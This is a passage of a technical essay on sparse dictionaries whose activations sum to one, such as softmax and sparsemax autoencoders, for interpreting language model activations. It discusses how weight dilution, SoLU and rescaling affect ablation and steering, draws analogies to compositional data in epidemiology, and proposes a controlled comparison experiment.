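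A dictionary might also need an atom to absorb spare weight, but not necessarily one at zero. An attention head adds its output to the residual stream, so an output of zero leaves the stream unchanged. A dictionary has to reproduce the whole activation vector, which is rarely close to zero. If the decoder adds a constant vector, a zero atom can absorb spare weight and leave the constant as the reconstruction. Without a constant, as in the Sparsemax SAE, an atom near the average activation would be more useful. Its feature would be active on most inputs and strongest on those with nothing distinctive about them, so a researcher looking at its top inputs might see no common theme or invent one. The papers on SpaDE and the Sparsemax SAE don't appear to report looking for such a feature.

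Absorbing spare weight doesn't fully restore information about size. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) studies how well attention can count spaces. If a text has n spaces and one boundary token with γ times the weight of a space, softmax gives the spaces a combined share of

n / (n + γ)

With γ = 100, a second space raises the share by 0.0097, but the 1,001st raises it by only 0.00008. Increasing γ helps with long texts, but one of the paper's designs limits γ, so it counts accurately only up to a certain length. Learned query and key projections remove this limit. Linear attention, which has no fixed total, counts exactly at every length. In a softmax dictionary, a spare feature with a fixed score would compress information about the other features the way the boundary token does for spaces.

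### Too many competitors

A fixed total also becomes harder to divide usefully as the number of items grows. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every softmax weight shrinks in proportion to 1/L, where L is the number of tokens. In a dictionary, L would be the number of features. With 49,152 features, one feature would need a score about 10.8 higher than the others, if they all had equal scores, to get half the weight. With sparsemax, a lead of 1 would give it all the weight, regardless of the number of features.

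Mudarisov and colleagues also tested GPT-2 on chapters of *War and Peace*, measuring how far the most heavily weighted tokens stood apart from the rest. When they counted more than about 6% of tokens as selected, the separation was statistically indistinguishable from that expected for a random selection. Lowering the softmax temperature, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor, makes the weights more selective. It also makes them more sensitive to small changes in the scores, which can destabilize training. SpaDE's scale λ involves a similar trade-off, since a larger λ lets a smaller change in the input move weight from one prototype to another.

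*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dilution with α-entmax, which gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. Models that used it with a learned temperature handled some synthetic tasks at up to 1,000 times the training length. This keeps attention focused, but the weights still sum to one, so they don't measure how much relevant material there was in total.

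### Softmax linear units

Interpretability researchers tried a related idea on language models themselves in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted to train transformers whose individual neurons would be easier to understand. They replaced the usual activation function in the feedforward layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

The softmax weights sum to one over the neurons in a layer, but multiplying each weight by its neuron's score x leaves the activations with no fixed total. Scores of (2, 1.5, 0.5) give activations of about (1.09, 0.50, 0.06), and doubling the scores gives about (2.82, 0.78, 0.04). Strong neurons suppress weak ones, as in a softmax code, but the strongest activation can keep growing with the scores.

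Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from spent one or two minutes looking at the text that activated it most. In models with up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%. SoLU by itself made a model perform like an ordinary one 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after it restored nearly all of the lost performance.

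However, the added step also undid part of the design. LayerNorm rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so it cancels any factor that they have in common, including the denominator of the softmax:

LN(x · softmax(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The normalization to one changed the activations that the evaluators studied, which were taken before LayerNorm, but not the values that the rest of the network received. When SoLU shrank a feature because it was spread across many neurons, LayerNorm could enlarge it again.

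Elhage and colleagues found signs that this happened. One of them sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", and unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm than before it, especially at low activations. The check was informal, and the person sorting knew which examples were which. In a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between the other two models, so softmax may not account for all of the improvement. Elhage and colleagues later added that they had become more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones.

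SoLU influenced how the network arranged its features during training, whereas a dictionary describes a network that has already been trained. SoLU's gains in interpretability may therefore not carry over to dictionaries, but its problem with rescaling could. Suppose a dictionary multiplied its scores by softmax weights and then restored the input norm after decoding. On an input with no strong feature, the activations would all be near zero, but the last step would scale them up until the reconstruction had the same norm as the input. A researcher would have to measure each feature's activation after the rescaling to see what it contributed.

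## Interventions: ablating and steering features that share a total

To test whether a network uses a feature, researchers change the feature and watch the output. This is simple in an ordinary dictionary because the reconstruction is a sum in which each feature has its own term. Changing a feature with atom d from its old activation p to a new value v changes the reconstruction by

(v − p)d

and leaves every other term alone. Setting v to zero ablates the feature, and setting it above p steers toward the feature. Researchers can add this difference to the original activation vector, which preserves whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

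Many interventions use only the atom and skip the code. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, looked for features that mark a text's language. They ablated a feature by removing everything in the activation vector x that lay along its atom:

x′ = x − (d̂·x)d̂

where d̂ is the atom rescaled to length 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating two features for Portuguese or German made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others. (Ablating the English features did almost nothing, perhaps because English is spread over many features.) To steer the model toward a language, Wong and colleagues averaged the activations of its features over sample sentences, combined the atoms in those proportions, rescaled the result to length 1 and added a multiple of it.

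### Three ways to change one feature

A sum-to-one code can't change in only one place. Lundborg and Pfister (2023), in *Perturbation-based Effect Measures for Compositional Data*, make the general point that a change to a set of proportions must specify what happens to all of them. Suppose a researcher wants to raise the third feature of the sparsemax code (0.75, 0.25, 0) to 0.5. There are three ways to proceed:

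1. Ignore the code and add half of the third atom to the activation vector.
2. Set the third activation to 0.5 and leave the others alone, so that the total drifts to 1.5.
3. Set the third activation to 0.5 and rescale the others to total 0.5.

The first two give the same result, since both add half of the third atom. They can also produce vectors outside the atoms' convex hull, which no valid code could reconstruct.

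If the dictionary has a constant vector, adding some vector s to every atom and subtracting s from the constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged, because the activations sum to one. But steering by adding half an atom now also adds half of s, so two dictionaries with identical reconstructions can give different steering vectors for the same feature. This can't happen in an ordinary dictionary, where the total varies and shifting the atoms would change the reconstructions. The Sparsemax SAE avoids the problem because it has no constant.

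To see what rescaling does, let r be the average of all the other atoms, weighted by their activations. The reconstructions before and after are

x̂ = pd + (1 − p)r

x̂′ = vd + (1 − v)r

Rescaling preserves the proportions among the other features, so r stays the same. Solving the first equation for r, substituting it into the second and subtracting x̂ gives

x̂′ − x̂ = ((v − p)/(1 − p)) (d − x̂)

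If there is a constant vector, d here means the atom plus the constant, so shifting the atoms no longer matters.

The reconstruction moves some fraction of the way toward the atom, rather than a fixed distance in the atom's direction. In the example, p is 0 and v is 0.5, so it moves halfway. The new code is (0.375, 0.125, 0.5), and the contributions of the first two features have halved. The same edit moves different inputs in different directions, and hardly moves an input that is already near the atom.

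Rescaling is also not the only way to make room for the third feature. The values in the table are for three perpendicular atoms of length 10 and original scores of (2, 1.5, 0.5).

| How the third activation reaches 0.5 | New code | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add half of the atom, or let the total drift | (0.75, 0.25, 0.5) | (7.5, 2.5, 5) |
| Rescale the others | (0.375, 0.125, 0.5) | (3.75, 1.25, 5) |
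| Raise the third score to 2 and apply sparsemax again | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | (5, 0, 5) |
| Take all the weight from the first feature | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5, 5) |

If the second feature stands for French, the first and fourth edits leave it unchanged, the second halves it and the third removes it, though "set the third feature to 0.5" describes all four. *Instrumental variable estimation for compositional treatments* (Ailer, Müller and Kilbertus, 2025) raises a similar objection to claims about the effect of bacterial diversity on health. Infinitely many changes to a set of proportions raise its diversity by the same amount, and we have no reason to expect them all to have the same effect.

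### Ablation with rescaling

Setting v = 0 in the formula ablates the feature and moves the reconstruction away from its atom by p/(1 − p) times the distance between them. This step is small when the feature's activation is small. For anger, the first feature in the example, p/(1 − p) is 3, and the code becomes (0, 1, 0). Ablating anger also makes French four times as strong, so any change in the output could be due to the loss of anger or the increase in French. If a feature has all the weight, the ablation is undefined because the other activations are all zero and can't be rescaled to sum to one.

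Ablating a feature can strengthen the concept it is supposed to remove. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the atoms at 1, 2 and 3 stood for weak, medium and strong anger, and an input of 2.2 had the code (0, 0.8, 0.2). Ablating the middle feature and rescaling the code to sum to one gives (0, 0, 1), which raises the reconstructed anger from 2.2 to 3. Removing everything along the anger direction, as Wong and colleagues do with language, would remove all three atoms' contributions.

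Near-duplicate features cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose three features for children have activations of 0.2 each, and a fourth feature, for an apple, has 0.4. In an ordinary dictionary, ablating one of the three reduces the children's combined activation from 0.6 to 0.4. With rescaling, it falls only to 0.5, because the two remaining features rise to 0.25 each. The ablated feature would therefore look less important than it is.

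### Taking the weight from a zero atom

If the weight comes from a single feature with atom d₀, the reconstruction changes by (v − p)(d − d₀). When d₀ is a zero atom, this becomes (v − p)d, as in an ordinary dictionary. The code (0.03, 0.02, 0.95) from the zero-atom example represents activations of 3 and 2 in units of one hundredth. Changing the first entry to 0.5 and the last to 0.48 raises the first activation from 3 to 50 and leaves the second at 2.

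The available weight limits how strongly a feature can be steered, since the first entry can't rise above 0.98 without reducing the second. Ablation has no such limit, because any weight removed from the feature can move to the zero atom.

A trained dictionary may instead put its spare weight on an atom near the average activation. Moving weight from that atom to a concept's atom would add a multiple of the difference between the concept and a typical input. A common steering method that uses no dictionary adds a similar vector, the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on neutral examples.

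### The effect of a substitution

Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with diets and daily schedules. *A causal inference perspective on the analysis of compositional data* (Arnold, Berrie and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two effects of eating more fat. The total effect is the change in body weight from adding fat to a diet and leaving the rest alone, which raises energy intake. The relative effect is the change from replacing protein and carbohydrate with fat, so that energy intake stays the same. The two can differ greatly. When the total can't vary, as with the hours in a day, only the relative effect can be estimated. *Depicting deterministic variables within directed acyclic graphs* describes relative effects as joint effects, because one part increases while others decrease.

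Editing a sum-to-one code and rescaling it therefore measures the effect of replacing a mixture of the other features with one feature. The sign of this effect can depend on what the feature replaces, as with gradients for sparsemax scores. Suppose the network's score for a next word is a weighted average of 6 for the first atom, 2 for the second and 3 for the third.

| Starting code | Word score before | After rescaling to give the third feature 0.5 | After adding half of the third atom |
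|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75, 0.25, 0) | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Adding half of the third feature's atom raises the word's score by 1.5 in both cases. With rescaling, the score falls by 1 in the first case and rises by 0.5 in the second. It falls in the first case because the third feature mostly replaces one that raises the score more.

However, Arnold and colleagues' conclusion about fixed totals is less restrictive here than it is for daily schedules, because a researcher can add an atom to an activation vector but can't add an hour to the day. The total is fixed in the code, not in the network, so researchers can still measure total effects by editing the network directly. But they can't describe such an edit as a change to one activation in a valid code unless the dictionary has a zero atom with enough weight to offset the change.

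Even under ideal conditions, shares are a poor unit for describing a change in intensity. Lundborg and Pfister show that adding a fixed amount to one part changes its share by an amount that depends on the total, which the proportions don't record. In the earlier example, one message had anger and French intensities of 1 and 1, and another had 3 and 3, so anger's share was 0.5 in both. Adding 1 to anger raises its share to 0.67 in the first message and 0.57 in the second. When anger is multiplied instead, its new share doesn't depend on the total. Doubling anger changes a plain proportion from p to 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for both messages. But steering is often used to introduce an absent concept, which multiplication can't do.

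### Dose and side effects in ordinary dictionaries

Researchers steering with ordinary dictionaries commonly express the dose as a multiple of the feature's highest activation on a sample of data. Others choose the dose relative to the length of the activation vectors, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) did in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They rescaled each atom to length 1, multiplied it by a dose between −1,000 and +1,000, and added it to the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, whose vectors had an average length of about 1,577 on the prompts. For a Llama model whose vectors had an average length of 35, they used doses of up to 10.

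Increasing the dose of a feature did not always produce more of its concept. One Qwen feature was most active on text in which an AI disclaims having feelings or opinions. When asked about itself, the unsteered model gave such disclaimers 87.5% of the time. At a dose of +500, it often answered like a contemplative philosopher instead, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At +1,000, it gave no disclaimers.

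Side effects also depended on which features changed together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features related to philosophy, AI disclaimers and wonder. Steering against any one of them at −500 did not disrupt unrelated tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup. Steering against all three at once filled the recipe with placeholder text. A check for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 answers under joint steering, compared with 6 of 2,400 under steering with random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount, so the size of the combined edit does not fully explain the effect.

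This result suggests a risk in rescaling, which weakens every other active feature at once. Testing those features one at a time may not show what happens when they all weaken together. The comparison is inexact because a dose of −500 goes well past the point where a feature is absent, while rescaling only brings activations closer to zero.

The study also casts doubt on how researchers check for damage. Standard detectors, which look for repetitive loops and abnormal length, detected no degeneration in some conditions where word variety had fallen to a third of its normal level.

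### What a ceiling of one changes

In a sum-to-one dictionary, no activation can exceed one. If a feature's highest activation on a dataset is 0.4, steering can raise it to at most 2.5 times that value. If its activation already reaches one on some inputs, as sparsemax allows, steering can't exceed that maximum. At an activation of one, the reconstruction consists only of that feature's atom. Applying the rescaling formula beyond that point makes the other activations negative. In the example, raising the third feature to 1.5 gives (−0.375, −0.125, 1.5), which still sums to one but isn't a valid code.

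The ceiling restricts steering less than it seems to, because the sublayers of most modern transformers read normalized vectors. Rearranging the rescaling formula gives

x̂′ = ((1 − v)/(1 − p)) · [x̂ + ((v − p)/(1 − v)) d]

The factor in front only changes the length. Apart from that, rescaling a feature to v is equivalent to adding (v − p)/(1 − v) times its atom. In the example, rescaling the third feature to 0.5 gives (3.75, 1.25, 5), which has the same direction as (7.5, 2.5, 10), the result of adding the whole atom. For a feature that starts at zero, the equivalent doses are:

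| New activation | Multiple of the atom with the same effect on direction |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The ceiling of one on a feature's activation compresses the scale of steering doses but doesn't limit how large a dose can be. Near the ceiling, small differences in activation correspond to large differences in dose. A share of 0.5 should not be treated as equivalent to adding half an atom, because their effects on direction differ by a factor of two.

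The formula also shows that steering with an ordinary dictionary involves some substitution. Adding a large multiple of an atom makes the vector longer, so every other concept shrinks when the next sublayer divides by the length. Rescaling activations to keep their sum at one differs mainly in that it also tends to shorten the vector when the atoms point in different directions, which gives later sublayers' outputs more influence. The equivalence is exact only when the reconstruction replaces the activation vector, because if the researcher keeps the reconstruction error, the error does not shrink with the rest.

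### Steering toward a location

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of steering with a sum-to-one dictionary or of ablating its features one at a time. Hindupur and colleagues mention control over a model's behavior as a major motivation for sparse autoencoders, but their main experiments with SpaDE don't include steering. For the Sparsemax SAE, the closest test is Wang and colleagues' masking experiment on CLIP, which kept a few features at the values the encoder gave them and did not try other values.

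The nearest tested alternative is a statistical model of activation space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into up to 32,000 overlapping regions. Each region has a center μ and ten directions along which its activations vary. For any input, the model computes the probability that it belongs to each region, and these probabilities sum to one. To steer toward a region, they replaced x with

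(1 − α)x + αμ

for α between 0 and 1. This is the rescaling formula with a region's center in place of the atom, applied to the whole activation vector.

The experiment compared steering toward centers with adding atoms from ordinary dictionaries, using 15 doses and 250 randomly chosen regions or features per setting. A language model rated the text for fluency and for how well it expressed the target concept, and each region or feature received the score from its best dose. On Gemma, steering toward centers roughly doubled the median score. On Llama, it raised the median by about a third overall but did not help at one of the two layers. Telling Gemma or Llama what to discuss worked better than either steering method.

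This is encouraging for dictionaries whose atoms are locations, but it doesn't show that moving toward a location is better than adding a vector. As above, the edit gives the activation the same direction as adding α/(1 − α) times the center, so the centers may just have been better steering vectors than the atoms. The prompt was always "I think that", which contains almost nothing for the edit to erase, so the experiment could not measure the main drawback of rescaling. The descriptions of regions and features also came from different procedures, which could have affected the concept ratings.

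In the same study, Shafran and colleagues tested whether editing selected components could change specific information that Gemma used. The results suggest that the centers of regions are enough for some interventions but not for others. For facts such as a place's continent or language, using only the centers worked about as well as also using the directions within regions. For the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without those directions. A sum-to-one dictionary might do better, because it can mix nearby atoms to describe a position between them. The region probabilities indicate which region an input belongs to and were not trained to describe such positions.

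### A fair comparison

A sum-to-one dictionary can differ from an ordinary one both in its atoms and in how researchers edit its code. To separate the effects of these differences, researchers could train both kinds of dictionary on the same activations, with the same number of atoms and the same average number of active features. They would then try two edits on each dictionary, adding a vector and moving toward a location. For an ordinary dictionary, whose atoms are usually directions of length 1, the location could be the average activation vector over inputs that strongly activate the feature. A third dictionary could have a built-in zero atom.

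The prompts should contain at least two independent concepts, such as anger and French. The experimenter would raise or ablate the anger feature and check whether the model still writes in French. The features should represent the same concepts in every dictionary, and raters should see the same descriptions of them.

Comparisons between dictionaries should use doses that move the activation vector the same distance and change its direction and length by the same amounts, since equal activation values mean different things in different dictionaries. Reporting the full range of doses would reveal reversals like the one in the disclaimer experiment. The most informative comparison would be how much French each method removes for the same increase in anger.

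Random controls are also essential. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) studied a different sum-to-one representation, grouping features of Gemma-2-9B into clusters and describing each cluster's activity by weights on a few corner points, with the weights summing to one. Steering toward a corner produced text that matched the corner's description with scores of 0.118 to 0.419 across eight clusters. Three clusters of randomly grouped features scored between 0.150 and 0.358, and only one real cluster beat the best random one. For a sum-to-one dictionary, the control should include moving the same distance toward a random location. Any such move weakens what is already in the activation, so this control would show how much damage comes from the weakening alone.

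To measure side effects, the experimenter could follow Fereidouni and colleagues, who subtracted the average accuracy lost on other concepts from the accuracy lost on the target concept. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's results suggest also measuring word variety.

If the network responds only to direction, adding an atom should give the same results as rescaling once the doses are converted with the formula above. Any remaining difference would come from the vector's length or from the preserved reconstruction error. The methods should differ more clearly under ablation, because returning weight to a zero atom leaves French unchanged, while rescaling strengthens it.
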